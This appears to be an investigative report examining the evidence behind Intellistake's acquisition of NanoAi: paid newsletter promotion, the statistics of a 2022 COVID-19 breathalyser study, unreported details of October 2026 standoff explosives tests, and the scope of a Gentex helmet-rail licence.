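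The 2026 contracts total up to US$555,000, or about C$766,000. If Think Ink spends its budget evenly, one month of its work will cost about C$46,000, nearly the same as Intellistake's revenue for the first quarter of 2026. Google Finance lists C$54,860 in research and development spending for that quarter, although Intellistake relies on outside consultants and may record some of their work under other headings.

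Intellistake describes all the firms as independent of the company. It paid none of the 2026 fees in securities, which removes one common conflict of interest, because a promoter who receives shares can profit by pushing up the price and then selling.

FSN and its directors and officers owned 333,333 Intellistake shares when FSN took the contract, according to company releases on Barchart and Stockwatch, so they stood to gain if the share price rose. The shares would have cost almost exactly C$50,000 at the June 2025 offering price, so FSN may have bought them in that offering. At the C$2.54 that investors paid in November, they were worth about C$847,000, more than three times FSN's maximum fee. Intellistake disclosed the holding and said it would pay the fee from the C$1.3 million it had just raised, so up to a fifth of that financing could go to one marketing contract.

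The promotion does not explain most of the rise in Intellistake's share price in the summer of 2026. By 17 July, two weeks before the first of that year's listed promotion contracts began, the shares had made about two-thirds of their climb from the June low to the 11 August close. The deal announcement and the new marketing both came before that close, and there is no good way to separate their effects. The gain did not last, and by 3 September the shares had fallen to US$0.26 on the American market, or about C$0.36.

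### What the newsletters disclosed

British Columbia's Securities Act requires a company, and anyone doing investor relations for it, to mark their material clearly and conspicuously as issued by the company or on its behalf. US publishers are also subject to section 17(b) of the US Securities Act of 1933, which requires anyone who publicises a security for payment from its issuer to disclose the payment and its amount. Paid promotion is lawful if the parties follow these rules, and many small listed companies use it.

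The newsletters from 2025 carry both kinds of disclosure. Freedom Financial News' *One Tiny Company Just Got a $90M Brain* opens by stating that it is distributed on Intellistake's behalf. Further down, its publisher, Freedom Financial Research, discloses that it received $90,000 through a third party, Equitrend Data, and calls itself "extremely biased". The contract began on 23 July 2025, the day Intellistake appointed Mario Casiraghi to its advisory board. The newsletter is entirely about his appointment, which the publisher presented as a "signal flare" for investors. The publisher also warned that the existing money system was close to collapse.

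Another issue of Freedom Financial News disclosed the $100,000 payment, but its sales pitch conflicted with its own small print. The publisher promoted Intellistake's IntelliScope software, which was supposed to be a collection of AI agents, as "a working platform, under active internal testing". In the small print below the signature, it told readers that Intellistake had not yet developed its AI agents and had no customers.

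The paid promotion isn't evidence for or against NanoAi's sensor, since a company with an excellent product might pay for the same advertising. But repeating a claim can make it look corroborated. An investor who sees the 0.80-second explosives result in an email, a video and an online article may be seeing the same company claim three times.

Unpaid material needs the same care. Cantech Letter, a Canadian technology news site, carries Intellistake's 22 October release in the format of an ordinary article, with Intellistake Technologies Corp. named as the author and a celebratory headline about more than 2,000 successful tests.

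## The 2022 breath study

Intellistake's main scientific evidence for NanoAi's technology is the COVID-19 breathalyser study that Banga and colleagues published in *Scientific Reports* in March 2022. They built a handheld device that measures nitric oxide in breath and tested it on patients at Cleveland Clinic Abu Dhabi. The device identified every infected patient, as Intellistake told investors in August 2026. But the study probably included only 27 infected patients, and the device also gave positive results for about one in eight uninfected patients.

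### How the sensor turns a gas into a current

Nitric oxide is a gas that the body makes, and inflamed airways release more of it. Banga and colleagues expected COVID-19 to raise its level in breath, partly because another team had found that NOX2, an enzyme involved in inflammation, was over 40% more active in COVID-19 patients than in controls. This evidence is indirect because the other team measured the enzyme, not the gas.

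More direct evidence comes from *Exhaled nitric oxide detection for diagnosis of COVID-19 in critically ill patients* (2021). Ohio State University researchers used a different nitric oxide sensor on 46 ventilated patients in intensive care and identified COVID-19 with 88% accuracy on admission. The gas therefore seems to give some indication of the disease, at least in people far sicker than those who would walk through a screening point.

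The breathalyser detects the body's reaction to an infection, not the virus. NanoAi Technologies went further when it launched its Analyzer in 2024, saying the device could identify viruses from "a simple air sample". A nitric oxide sensor could not detect a virus in the air of an empty room. The Analyzer may contain other sensors, but there does not appear to be a published study of one that detects viruses themselves.

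The sensor consists of a small drop of ionic liquid on top of gold electrodes shaped like interlocking combs, with teeth 0.2 mm wide. The ionic liquid is a salt that is liquid at room temperature, conducts electricity and barely evaporates. The researchers picked it after computer modelling suggested that it would attract nitric oxide strongly.

Nitric oxide from the breath enters the liquid and diffuses down to the gold. The device applies 1 volt, which makes the molecules exchange electrons with the electrode, and the moving electrons form a current. The Cottrell equation relates the current to the amount of gas:

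$$i = \frac{nFAc\sqrt{D}}{\sqrt{\pi t}}$$

Here *i* is the current, *n* the number of electrons each molecule exchanges, *F* a constant (the charge on a mole of electrons), *A* the area of the electrode, *c* the concentration of the gas, *D* a measure of how fast it diffuses, and *t* the time since the voltage came on. Doubling the concentration doubles the current. The current also fades with time, so readings are comparable only if the device takes them the same number of seconds after the voltage comes on. The researchers used the current at 5 seconds in the laboratory and at 6 seconds in the handheld device.

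To calibrate the sensor, the researchers mixed nitric oxide with nitrogen at 50, 100, 150 and 250 parts per billion. The detection limit Intellistake quotes, 50 parts per billion, is the lowest of these concentrations and comes from tests in clean nitrogen, not breath. Doctors who use exhaled nitric oxide to assess asthma usually treat an adult's reading as low if it is under 25 parts per billion and high if it is over 50. A sensor with this limit might detect a raised level but could not measure a normal one. It also cannot distinguish a rise caused by COVID-19 from one caused by asthma.

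The sensor distinguished nitric oxide from some other gases. At 100 parts per billion, nitric oxide produced a current of 700 nanoamperes, while nitrogen, carbon dioxide, methanol and acetone produced about 100 nanoamperes on average. This is a good laboratory result, but breath contains many more compounds.

### From a current to a positive result

A user presses a button and waits while the device measures the surrounding air. The user then breathes out through a disposable mouthpiece for up to six seconds, and the device measures the breath. Subtracting the first reading from the second should correct for whatever was already in the air.

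The remaining signal is tiny, and humidity, temperature and pressure affect it. Additional sensors record those conditions for both the room and the breath. Software filters out noise, examines the slope, curvature and final level of the signal, and compares the result with a threshold. A reading above the threshold counts as positive for COVID-19.

Readings also drifted lower over repeated tests, so the researchers added electrical steps to reset the sensor between patients. They redesigned the airflow too, because the sensor worked best when breath reached it at a shallow angle and low pressure.

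Lowering the threshold catches more infected people but also causes more false alarms, so anyone can reach 100% sensitivity by setting it low enough. Banga and colleagues write that they first trained the algorithm empirically and then fine-tuned it with "accumulated experimental and clinical data". They do not say whether that clinical data included the patients in the published results. If it did, the accuracy figures are probably too high, because the researchers would have tuned the device on the same people they tested. The usual remedy is to fix the threshold first and then test new patients, ideally at another hospital.

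### The patients in Abu Dhabi

The hospital's ethics board approved the study on 21 May 2020, early in the pandemic, and the patients gave written consent. The paper includes very little else about them, and does not report how the hospital chose them, how many had symptoms, how ill they were, or whether any had asthma or smoked. If the infected patients were mostly very ill and the others mostly healthy, the two groups were easier to tell apart than infected and uninfected people would be at an airport.

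The researchers also do not name the test they used to establish which patients were infected, which they needed to calculate sensitivity. They describe RT-PCR, a laboratory test for the virus's genetic material, as the gold standard for COVID-19, and they may well have used it. They do not say how soon before or after the breath test this other test took place, or whether the people running the device already knew who was infected.

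The paper discloses that four of its seven authors, Craig Micklich, Ben Micklich, Kordel France and Bret Cardwell, had a "significant interest" in SOTECH Health, the company then developing the breathalyser. The University of Texas at Dallas reviewed the conflict, and the authors state that it played no role in the design, analysis or writing. The study is not independent of the people who stood to gain from it, although developers often test their own devices first and disclosing the interest was the right thing to do.

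### Why the percentages fit 81 patients

Intellistake told investors that the study covered 84 subjects, with 100% sensitivity, 87.04% specificity and 91.36% accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of infected people the test catches, specificity is the share of uninfected people it correctly clears, and accuracy is the share of all results that are right. The paper reports the same percentages and gives the number 84 in its results and methods, but a group of 84 subjects cannot produce those percentages.

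An accuracy of 91.36% corresponds to 74 correct results from 81 patients, and 81 is the only total up to 84 that can produce this figure. With 84 patients, 76 correct results would give 90.48% and 77 would give 91.67%. The paper's introduction also gives the number of subjects as 81.

Banga and colleagues publish only percentages, but these imply the counts. The sensitivity is 100%, so all seven errors must be false positives. Seven false positives are 12.96% of 54 uninfected people, which leaves 27 infected.

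| Breath test | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 27 | 7 |
| Negative | 0 | 47 |

The three other patients may have given unusable breath samples or had no reference result, or one part of the paper may give an outdated total. Sensitivity would fall to 90% if all three were infected people whom the device missed, and specificity would fall to about 82% if all three were false alarms.

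Even without those three, 27 infected patients are too few to establish that the device never misses anyone. A device with a true sensitivity of 87.2% would still catch all 27 about one time in forty, since 0.872^27 is about 0.025. By the usual standard, the data are therefore compatible with any sensitivity from about 87% to 100%. A similar calculation gives a range of about 75% to 95% for the specificity.

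Intellistake adds that the result was statistically significant (p < 0.01). In the paper, that figure refers to the difference in measured current between infected and uninfected patients. It is good evidence that the two groups differed, but groups can differ on average even when many individual readings overlap.

### What the false alarms would mean in practice

A third of the patients in the study were infected, far more than is usual in a screening programme. If the study's figures hold and 1% of 10,000 people tested are infected, the device would detect all 100 infected people. It would also give false alarms for 12.96% of the other 9,900, or about 1,283 people.

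Only 100 of the 1,383 positive results, or about 7%, would be real, compared with 27 of 34, or 79%, in the study. The percentage is lower because the hypothetical group has many more uninfected people who can set off the same device. The specificity is also uncertain, so the number of false alarms could plausibly be as low as 500 or as high as 2,500.

Accuracy is a poor guide here. In the example, the breathalyser would be right 87% of the time, while a broken device that always gave a negative result would be right 99% of the time without detecting any cases.

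The breathalyser could still be useful as a first step. According to Medical Device Network, SOTECH planned to send people with a positive breath result for a standard COVID-19 test. In the example, that would mean 1,383 standard tests instead of 10,000. A negative breath result would be fairly reassuring, because even if the true sensitivity were only 87%, about 13 of the roughly 8,600 people who tested negative would be infected.

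Other developers have produced stronger evidence. *Clinical trial and detection of SARS-CoV-2 by a commercial breath analysis test* reports 92.6% sensitivity and 96.0% specificity for a device that analyses breath with terahertz radiation. The trial included 70 infected and 500 uninfected people in southern Brazil and named RT-qPCR as the reference. In the same crowd of 10,000, the device would raise about 396 false alarms and miss about seven infected people, but its sensitivity figure is based on more than twice as many infected patients.

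### The 2024 follow-up

In *E.Co.Tech Breathalyzer* (2024), Banga, France and colleagues tested 46 people in Texas with a later device based on the same technology to see whether smoking would interfere with it. Each participant took an iHealth rapid antigen test, which served as the reference, and then breathed into the device.

This version had several improvements. The mouthpiece contained a drying agent that kept the breath within a narrow range of humidity and temperature, and the phone app hid the results from both the participant and the person running the test. The researchers trained the software on 300 artificial breath samples, made in the laboratory from nitric oxide and dry air, so they did not have to rely on patients' results to set the threshold. (They also write that they set it to agree with the antigen test, so it is not entirely clear how separate the two steps were.)

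The device correctly cleared 41 people and gave four false positives. Only one participant tested positive on the antigen test, and the device missed that person.

One infected person is far too few to measure sensitivity, so this result neither refutes nor confirms the 2022 figure. The researchers nevertheless credit the technology with "high sensitivity and specificity" in their abstract. They also highlight that 97.62% of negative results were correct, but a device that always gave a negative result would have been right for 97.83% of the same people.

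The follow-up is more informative about false alarms. Its specificity was 91.11% (41 of 45 people), consistent with the 2022 result. The researchers suggest that underlying respiratory conditions may have caused the four false alarms, but they list conditions only for participants 17, 19 and 22, and the false alarms came from participants 5, 8, 11 and 21. Unless the two lists number participants differently, the explanation does not fit. They also write that asthma, flu and latent tuberculosis did not affect the device, but they base this on one participant with each condition.

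Some details in the paper are puzzling. The researchers write that they recruited only people who were negative for COVID-19, which is hard to reconcile with having an infected participant. They count 27 smokers in one place and 26 in another. France had an interest in SOTECH in 2022 but declared no competing interests in 2024, which would be correct if the interest had ended by then.

*Overview in Machine-Learning-Assisted Sensing Techniques for Monitoring COVID-19*, a review published in February 2026, repeats the two favourable percentages without mentioning the missed case, but does say that the technique still needs large clinical trials. Intellistake's August overview omits the 2024 study, although that study is the more recent test of the technology and investors would have reason to want it.

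### Regulatory clearance

SOTECH applied to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2021 for authorization of its breath test, but there is no sign that the FDA ever granted it. The FDA authorized its first COVID-19 breath test, from another company, InspectIR Systems, in April 2022. That test was still the only one authorized in March 2023, according to *Potential for Early Noninvasive COVID-19 Detection Using Electronic-Nose Technologies*.

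InspectIR's device is much less convenient. It is about the size of a carry-on suitcase and uses gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, laboratory methods that separate the chemicals in breath and identify them by mass. It looks for five compounds, not one. The FDA limited it to adults without symptoms and required a trained operator, according to APIC's *FDA Authorizes COVID-19 Breathalyzer Test* (2022). APIC, an association of infection-control professionals, adds that a molecular test should confirm any positive result. SOTECH had asked for permission to sell a home test, which people would use with nobody there to correct a faulty breath sample.

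The lack of an authorization does not prove that SOTECH's device failed. The company may have withdrawn its application, or demand for COVID-19 tests may have fallen before it finished the work. It had also won a grant from a US National Institutes of Health programme to develop the test, which suggests that outside experts thought the idea worth funding. But NanoAi would need a regulator's permission to sell the Analyzer for diagnosis in the United States. *Breath Tests in Infection Control* (Prosolek, 2026) describes significant research and regulatory hurdles that breath tests for bacterial infections face before clinics widely use them. Explosives detection may be appealing partly because it is outside the FDA's remit.

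### The 60,000 validation tests

NanoAi's total of more than 60,000 infection tests may include the 29,000 that Micklich cited in 2021, since SOTECH advertised the same 30-second results for its breathalyser. BetaKit and Pulse 2.0 report the total without explaining how NanoAi ran the tests.

There appear to be no published data behind the total. To interpret it, a reader would need to know which infections the device was meant to detect, how many people took part, how many were infected, what reference test the company used, and how often that test and the device gave different results. One person tested every morning for two months would account for about 60 tests. If nobody checked the results against another test, the 60,000 tests would show that the device runs reliably, but not that its results are accurate.

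The two published studies cover 130 people at most, or about 0.2% of the claimed 60,000 tests. Results from the other tests could be very valuable. If just 1% of the 60,000 tests were on infected people and the device had caught all 600 of them, the lower limit on its sensitivity would rise from 87% to over 99%. NanoAi could publish the results as a table of four numbers with a short description of the method. Intellistake should be able to see the underlying records during due diligence, and it would be odd to buy the company without asking for them.

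### Whether the result carries over to explosives

Intellistake argues in a release that the study matters for security because "the sensing process itself is not specific to disease detection". By this reasoning, a sensor that can find a few molecules of one substance in air can find others. It is safer to rely on the release's later statement that new applications "may require further testing and validation before deployment".

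The argument has some merit, because an electrode coated with ionic liquid can detect many substances, and Prasad's laboratory has used the approach on several. Banga and colleagues cite the laboratory's 2020 paper on using ionic liquids to study nitro compounds, the chemical family that includes TNT. That paper is more relevant to explosives than the breath study, but Intellistake does not mention it.

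However, the researchers chose this ionic liquid because it attracts nitric oxide, so a sensor for another substance may need a different coating. The February 2026 review describes finding suitable materials for each new target as complex and intensive work. Micklich's plan to stack several sensors on one device would multiply that work, since each sensor would need its own coating, calibration and threshold.

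Another problem is that some explosives give off very little vapour. A person blows nitric oxide straight onto the breathalyser's sensor, but at room temperature the air directly above solid RDX contains only a few parts per trillion of RDX vapour, about one ten-thousandth of the device's detection limit. Others give off much more, so the difficulty depends heavily on which explosive NanoAi is testing.

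A sensor on a helmet would also lack the breathalyser's controlled conditions, because it would have no mouthpiece to direct the air, dry it or regulate its pressure. The breathalyser compares a breath with the surrounding air, but a standoff sensor has to find its target in that air. It would need another baseline, such as a reading from earlier in the patrol, which would shift whenever a truck passed.

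False alarms are also harder to tolerate when screening for bombs, because bombs are much rarer than infections. If an airport screened 100,000 passengers a day and one of them carried explosives, a false-alarm rate of 12.96% would mean almost 13,000 false alarms. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 100. The explosives sensor may do far better than the breathalyser, but only tests on explosives can show that. Intellistake reported the first large batch of such tests in October 2026.

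### What peer review establishes

In an August headline, Intellistake described NanoAi's detection process as "validated" by a leading scientific publisher, and Dussault called the study independent evidence. Peer review is a more limited check, in which outside scientists judge whether a manuscript's methods are sound and its conclusions follow from the data. They do not normally repeat the experiment, handle the device or inspect patients' records. *Scientific Reports* asks its reviewers to judge technical soundness, not how important or commercially useful the work is.

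The paper's reviewers evidently missed some errors. Besides the mismatch between 81 and 84 patients, the text gives the patients' currents in picoamperes, while the caption to the same graph gives them in nanoamperes, which are a thousand times larger. Banga and colleagues also write that the breathalyser proved superior to other screening techniques, but they report no head-to-head comparison. These errors do not make the main finding wrong.

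Independent validation would require researchers with no stake in the device to test it on new patients, using a threshold fixed beforehand. Nobody appears to have published such a study of this breathalyser. Dussault encouraged investors to read the full paper, which describes a promising prototype for COVID-19 screening but includes no experiments on explosives or drugs and no measurements from a distance.

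## The October 2026 explosives tests

NanoAi began testing its standoff sensor on an explosive on 8 October 2026, at a laboratory it calls the Dallas-Richardson Op Center. Two days earlier, Intellistake (2026) had introduced the testing team, which is led by a former Navy SEAL and includes people with backgrounds in engineering, science and military logistics. Over the next three weeks, Intellistake reported that the sensor had detected an explosive from ten feet away in under a second, passed more than 2,000 tests, and then detected a different explosive.

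These results are far more relevant to the planned product than the breath study is. They would be impressive if an outside laboratory repeated them. But Intellistake has not said how many tests failed or how the sensor responded when no explosive was present, so outsiders cannot tell how reliable the sensor is.

### What Intellistake reported

The first result came on 15 October, with a video. The sensor sampled the surrounding air for 30 seconds to set a baseline. According to Sterling, it then registered the explosive 0.80 seconds after the substance was placed 10 feet (3.05 metres) away. Intellistake calls the substance "Targeted Explosive Threat 001".

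A week later, Intellistake announced more than 2,000 successful tests against Threat 001 and the start of tests on a second explosive, Threat 002. Micklich said the team had planned to spend longer on the first explosive but moved on early because of the results. Tests on Threat 001 would continue.

The table lists what Sterling's account and the 22 October release contain about the first explosive.

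| Detail | Information given |
|---|---|
| Name of the explosive | None |
| Quantity | None |
| Distance | 10 feet in the filmed test |
| Time to detection | 0.80 seconds in the filmed test |
| Airflow in the room | None |
| Successful tests | More than 2,000 |
| Failed tests | None |
| Tests without an explosive | None |
| False alarms | None |
| Whether the testers knew when an explosive was present | None |
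| Outside observers | None |

The distance and time may not apply to the other tests. Intellistake describes all 2,000 tests as "standoff", but some could have taken place at three feet or taken ten seconds. It is also unclear whether the filmed test was typical or the best of many attempts.

A company selling to the military may have good reason not to publish the smallest amount of explosive its sensor can find. But the numbers of failed tests and false alarms would reveal little to an adversary, and NanoAi could publish them without naming the explosive.

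Some other developers disclose more. *MineReader detector sniffs out explosives without the middleman* (Szondy, 2026) describes a test in Brisbane of a mine detector that uses magnetic resonance. The detector's maker, MRead, and Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, used it to locate 50 grams of the explosive RDX up to 13 centimetres deep. This result doesn't indicate NanoAi's range, because the two devices work very differently, but it does include the substance detected, its quantity and its distance from the detector.

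### Why 2,000 successes give no detection rate

A detection rate is the number of detections divided by the number of attempts with an explosive present. Intellistake could truthfully have announced 2,000 successful tests whether NanoAi made 2,000 such attempts, a rate of 100%, or 4,000, a rate of 50%.

Even a perfect detection rate would not show how often the sensor gives false alarms. A faulty sensor that sounded an alarm 0.80 seconds after anyone put any object in front of it would pass all 2,000 tests. To expose the fault, testers would need blank trials with an otherwise identical object that contains no explosive.

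The filmed procedure makes blank trials especially important. The sensor took its baseline before the explosive was in place, so anything else that changed afterwards could also have set it off. Someone handling the explosive might have stirred the air, breathed towards the sensor or brought in a smell on their clothes. Humidity and temperature affected the signal from the 2022 breathalyser, and a person standing nearby can change both.

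A much smaller German test is easier to interpret because the number of trials is known and the detector had a chance to raise a false alarm. *Detection of explosives* (2021), from DLR, the German Aerospace Center, reports 170 experiments with a prototype mobile detector. The device correctly judged whether a sample was explosive in 99.4% of them, which works out at 169. The researchers had based its algorithm on 13 explosives and four harmless materials, including some that a person or a detector could easily mistake for explosives. Four harmless materials are not many, and a device may do better on substances its developers used to design it.

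NanoAi averaged about 200 successful tests per weekday over the ten weekdays from 8 October to 21 October, the day before the announcement. In an eight-hour day, that is one test every 2.4 minutes. If every test began with a 30-second baseline, the team had less than two minutes to remove the explosive, clear the air and start again.

That is feasible, particularly with several sensors running at once. But explosive residue can cling to surfaces, so one test could affect the next. NanoAi may also have counted several readings of the same sample as separate tests. A thousand readings of one sample on one afternoon would be much weaker evidence of reliability than a thousand fresh trials on different days.

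If the tests were independent and none failed, 2,000 of them would be enough to put the miss rate below about 0.15% with 95% confidence, at least under the same laboratory conditions. This estimate uses a statistical rule of thumb that after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

The same rule applies to false alarms. If NanoAi also ran 2,000 blank trials without an alarm, the false-alarm rate would probably be below 0.15%. This would be a very good laboratory result, but perhaps not good enough for a helmet, because a sensor that checked the air every 30 seconds could raise a false alarm every five or six hours at a rate of 0.15%.

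### The second explosive

On 29 October, Intellistake (2026) reported that NanoAi had detected a different explosive without changing the hardware. Intellistake presented this as progress towards sensors that can be updated in the field. No later test result appears to be public.

If one chip responds to many explosives, NanoAi might be able to add detection of new ones through software, without designing a new coating for each. This could matter more commercially than the 0.80-second figure.

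Before the result, Micklich had said that if the sensor read the second explosive "the same way", NanoAi would have something that "reads threats, not just one threat". A broad response makes new explosives easier to detect, but a sensor that gives the same signal for two explosives cannot tell them apart. It may also give that signal for a harmless chemical, such as a solvent or a cleaning product, which makes false alarms harder to avoid.

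In its 22 October release, Intellistake described Threat 002 only as "a second, distinct explosive". Knowing its chemistry would help to show how much the second detection adds. Two explosives from the same chemical family might well affect a sensor in similar ways, so detecting both would be less of an achievement than detecting two unrelated ones. The strongest result would be a different signal for each explosive and no alarm for a range of everyday substances.

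### How explosives detectors work

Instruments that analyse swabs heat them to turn any residue into vapour. Many then use ion mobility spectrometry, which charges the vapour's molecules and uses an electric field to pull the resulting ions through a tube of gas. Small, compact ions usually arrive sooner than large ones, and the instrument compares the arrival times with those of known explosives.

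Swabbing works well partly because even an invisible speck of solid explosive can contain far more molecules than the air around it.

Vapour detectors sample the air instead. *Standoff trace explosives vapor detection at meter distances* (2024), a paper from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that the explosives it targets produce vapour at levels from parts per trillion down to less than one part per quadrillion. The researchers used atmospheric flow tube-mass spectrometry, in which molecules pick up a charge as the air flows through a tube and a mass spectrometer then sorts them by mass. To detect explosives from a distance, they added a sampler that draws in a large volume of air.

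PNNL says its researchers detected traces from more than eight feet away, so NanoAi's ten feet would be a modest improvement in distance. A sensor small enough for a helmet would be a much larger improvement, since a mass spectrometer with a high-volume sampler is bulky.

A closer comparison is an electronic chip from 2014, which detected the explosive TATP from five metres and TNT from four, according to AFP's *Electronic chip zooms in on explosives* (2014). Both distances are greater than NanoAi's, and the developers named the explosives. When an explosive molecule binds to the chip's surface, it changes how well clusters of tiny transistors conduct electricity, according to analytica-world's *Nano-sized chip "sniffs out" explosives far better than trained dogs*. Fernando Patolsky, one of the developers, said the chip could detect some molecules at parts per quadrillion.

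NanoAi's distance is more believable because the chip, another small sensor, was already reported to work at a longer one. NanoAi's speed looks more unusual, since the chip's developers needed five seconds just to collect air through a paper filter. The chip's history also suggests that wide use could take years, because twelve years later, according to Intellistake, widely used field methods still require contact or close range.

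Optical methods avoid the problem of collecting vapour. A detector analyses light reflected or scattered from a surface lit by a laser or another source, and can distinguish chemicals because they absorb and scatter light differently. Janes, a defence publisher, reported on a NATO-sponsored project that uses ultraviolet lasers to look for traces of explosives on people from a distance. The project was part of a €5 million programme whose researchers demonstrated their technologies in a Rome Metro station. The Pacific Northwest laboratory is also working on optical detection to give guards more warning before a threat reaches a checkpoint, according to PNNL's *explosives detection*.

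NanoAi's sensor seems to belong with the vapour detectors. In August, Intellistake described the underlying process as a way to identify "trace airborne signatures" at parts per billion. In October it said that sensors give machines eyes and ears, "but not a nose", and that NanoAi's sensor would fill the gap. But Intellistake did not explain in its 22 October release how the sensor detects something ten feet away, and the meaning of the 0.80-second figure depends on that.

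### How vapour could travel ten feet in 0.80 seconds

If the sensor works like a nose, molecules from the explosive have to reach it. To cover the distance in the reported time, they would need an average speed of

$$v = \frac{3.05\ \text{m}}{0.80\ \text{s}} \approx 3.8\ \text{m/s}$$

That is about 14 km/h, a gentle breeze outdoors. Air in an ordinary ventilated room usually moves at around 0.2 metres per second or less, and at that speed the trip would take about 15 seconds.

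The vapour would have to move even faster if the sensor needed time to react. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, for example, it would have half a second to travel and would need to move at 6.1 metres per second. The handheld breathalyser used the current measured six seconds after its voltage came on, so the standoff sensor must work faster or monitor its signal continuously.

Without any airflow, the molecules would have to diffuse, meaning that they would spread through random collisions with the air. The typical time for this grows with the square of the distance:

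$$t \approx \frac{L^2}{2D}$$

Here *L* is the distance and *D* measures how fast the molecules spread. For a fairly large molecule such as TNT, *D* is roughly 6 × 10⁻⁶ square metres per second in air, which gives a diffusion time of about 775,000 seconds, or nine days. In 0.80 seconds, such a molecule would typically diffuse about three millimetres.

A pump or fan inside the sensor could not have drawn in air from ten feet away in time either. Suction pulls air from every direction, so it weakens quickly with distance. In an open room, the sensor would first have to take in most of the air within ten feet, and a sphere of that radius (3.05 metres) holds about 119 cubic metres. A household vacuum cleaner that moves 35 litres a second would need almost an hour to draw in that much, while NanoAi's sensor would have had less than a second.

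A fan behind the explosive is a much simpler possibility, because a jet of air stays concentrated over distance better than suction does. An ordinary desk fan can produce the required speed over a short distance. Using one would be a reasonable way to start testing, since it removes the uncertainty about whether any vapour reaches the sensor. But the result would apply only to a sensor directly downwind of an explosive, and a soldier could not count on the wind blowing the right way.

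Vapour could also have reached the sensor's surroundings before the timer started, if someone carried an open sample through the room or uncovered it early. The 0.80 seconds would then be the time between placing the sample and the alarm, rather than the time detection takes when no vapour is already present.

The sensor might also use light or some other signal that does not depend on airflow. Light crosses ten feet in about ten billionths of a second, so nearly all of the 0.80 seconds would be processing time. This would fit the speed but would be hard to reconcile with Intellistake's description of the sensor as a nose. The breath study would also be almost irrelevant, since the device in that study worked by letting gas touch an electrode.

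The sensor could also have reacted to something other than the explosive, such as a draught or a change in humidity. Trials without the explosive would quickly rule this out, and NanoAi may already have run them.

The airflow calculation shows that a vapour sensor would have needed moving air, or time for the vapour to spread before the test began. It does not show that the test failed. Intellistake could clarify whether either condition was met by briefly describing the set-up.

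Whether detection at ten feet is plausible also depends on the explosive. At room temperature, the air directly above solid TNT contains roughly 10 parts per billion of its vapour, less than the breathalyser's quoted detection limit of 50 parts per billion for nitric oxide. TATP evaporates much more readily and can reach tens of parts per million, so its vapour could be diluted a thousandfold on the way to the sensor and still be around that limit. A sensor no better than the breathalyser's could therefore plausibly detect some explosives at ten feet, but others would require a sensor thousands or millions of times more sensitive.

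### What a convincing trial would include

A fair trial has to measure misses and false alarms at the same setting. ASTM International, a standards body, has a test method for swab-based detectors that estimates the smallest amount of a substance for which a device will raise an alarm at least 90% of the time while clearing at least 90% of blank samples. The method does not cover standoff sensors, but NanoAi could apply the same approach at a series of distances.

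Before the tests, NanoAi would fix the hardware, the software and the alarm threshold, and write down what counts as a detection. A computer would then choose at random whether each trial used an explosive or a blank. The people running the sensor would not know which, and the blanks would be packaged and handled like the explosives. Some trials would include everyday substances such as fuel, perfume and cleaning products. The final report would cover every trial, including any that the team stopped or repeated.

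The trial would not have to be very large. By the same rule of thumb, 300 trials with an explosive and no misses would indicate a miss rate below about 1%, and 3,000 blanks with no alarms would indicate a false-alarm rate below about 0.1%. At October's pace of 200 tests a day, NanoAi could finish all 3,300 in less than four weeks. It would need to use several sensors and let the air clear between trials.

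The testers should also measure and vary the airflow. If moving air carries the vapour to the sensor, doubling the distance at the same air speed should add about 0.8 seconds to the detection time, and turning off the fan should add much more. If the sensor uses light, neither change should affect the time much. An afternoon of such tests could answer most of the questions about the mechanism, even if NanoAi doesn't publish the sensor's design.

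After that, the sensor would need trials outdoors and in busy places, where the wind changes and vehicles and people add chemicals to the air. Testers of trace detectors in public transport have put traces of explosives on some bag handles and zips, left others clean, and recorded both missed traces and false alarms. A helmet sensor would need a similar trial with people moving around.

An outside laboratory should run at least part of this work. One suitable place is the US Department of Homeland Security's Transportation Security Laboratory in New Jersey, which has tested a portable trace detector called the XD-2i. Recognised government and military agencies could obtain the full report on that test, according to Government Technology. NanoAi could share its sensor's results with potential buyers in a similar way, without publishing sensitive details. Intellistake could then tell investors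 which laboratory did the testing and how many trials, misses and false alarms it recorded.

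## The helmet licence and the planned software

NanoAi plans to put its sensor on military helmets with a powered rail from Gentex, and Intellistake wants to supply software that turns the readings into alerts. NanoAi has a licence to develop a helmet accessory, but nobody has announced an order for one. Intellistake's best-documented software project so far is for a solar-energy company.

### What RAILINK does

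Soldiers attach cameras, lights, radios and night-vision goggles to their helmets, often each with its own battery. Gentex's RAILINK rail powers such devices from a central battery pack through several connection points on the helmet, and the devices can exchange data through the same system. A NanoAi sensor on the rail could run without its own battery and might send a warning straight to a display in front of the wearer's eyes.

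Gentex developed the system for the US Department of Defense. The company reported that US Special Operations Command placed a second delivery order as soon as the first was complete. In May 2024, Gentex began to offer "limited quantities" to other customers, such as police forces, through its distributors and online shop (Gentex, 2024).

### What the licence allows

In January 2024, Gentex opened a programme for other companies to build accessories for the rail (Gentex, 2024). Selected companies get a free licence to its RAILINK patents and interface control documents, which specify how to connect a device. They can use these to develop and own compatible accessories.

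On 16 June 2025, Gentex (2025) announced that ten more companies had signed these licences. It named three: NanoAi, the camera maker MOHOC, and Advanced Material and Devices, which makes blast sensors. Gentex also offers partners optional technical help.

Under the licence, NanoAi pays Gentex no royalties for using the patents. But Gentex hasn't announced any payment to NanoAi or any commitment to buy its sensors. As Sterling put it, a development licence "is not a purchase order". In August, Intellistake mentioned customer contracts with Gentex only as a possibility, in the cautionary text at the end of a release.

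Gentex chooses its partners, so the licence is some evidence that it found NanoAi's idea interesting. But Gentex can license ten companies at little cost and see which of them produce something useful. It did not report testing the companies' products first. Its announcement included a company profile, probably supplied by NanoAi, that credited NanoAi with "the ability to detect explosives, ammunition and narcotics at standoff distances". At the time, NanoAi had shown standoff detection only in bench-level tests.

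On 13 October 2026, nearly 16 months later, Intellistake announced that NanoAi had the complete rail system and had started working with it. NanoAi needs the hardware to build an accessory, but having it is a modest milestone because Gentex had been selling the system commercially since 2024. Intellistake said on 22 October that engineers from NanoAi and Gentex would work together on the integration "over the coming months". It also said that NanoAi's technology was still in development and had "not yet been commercially deployed".

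The integration could be difficult. The sensor has to run on the power available from the helmet, stay light enough to wear for hours, and survive rain and knocks. It would also sit a few inches from the wearer's mouth, where every breath changes the humidity of the air it samples.

Dussault and Micklich have started looking for buyers. In October they attended the US Army's largest annual meeting with industry, where they met defence customers that Intellistake (2026) called "prospective". The Gentex licence probably does not count towards the vesting targets, because they refer to future contracts and revenue.

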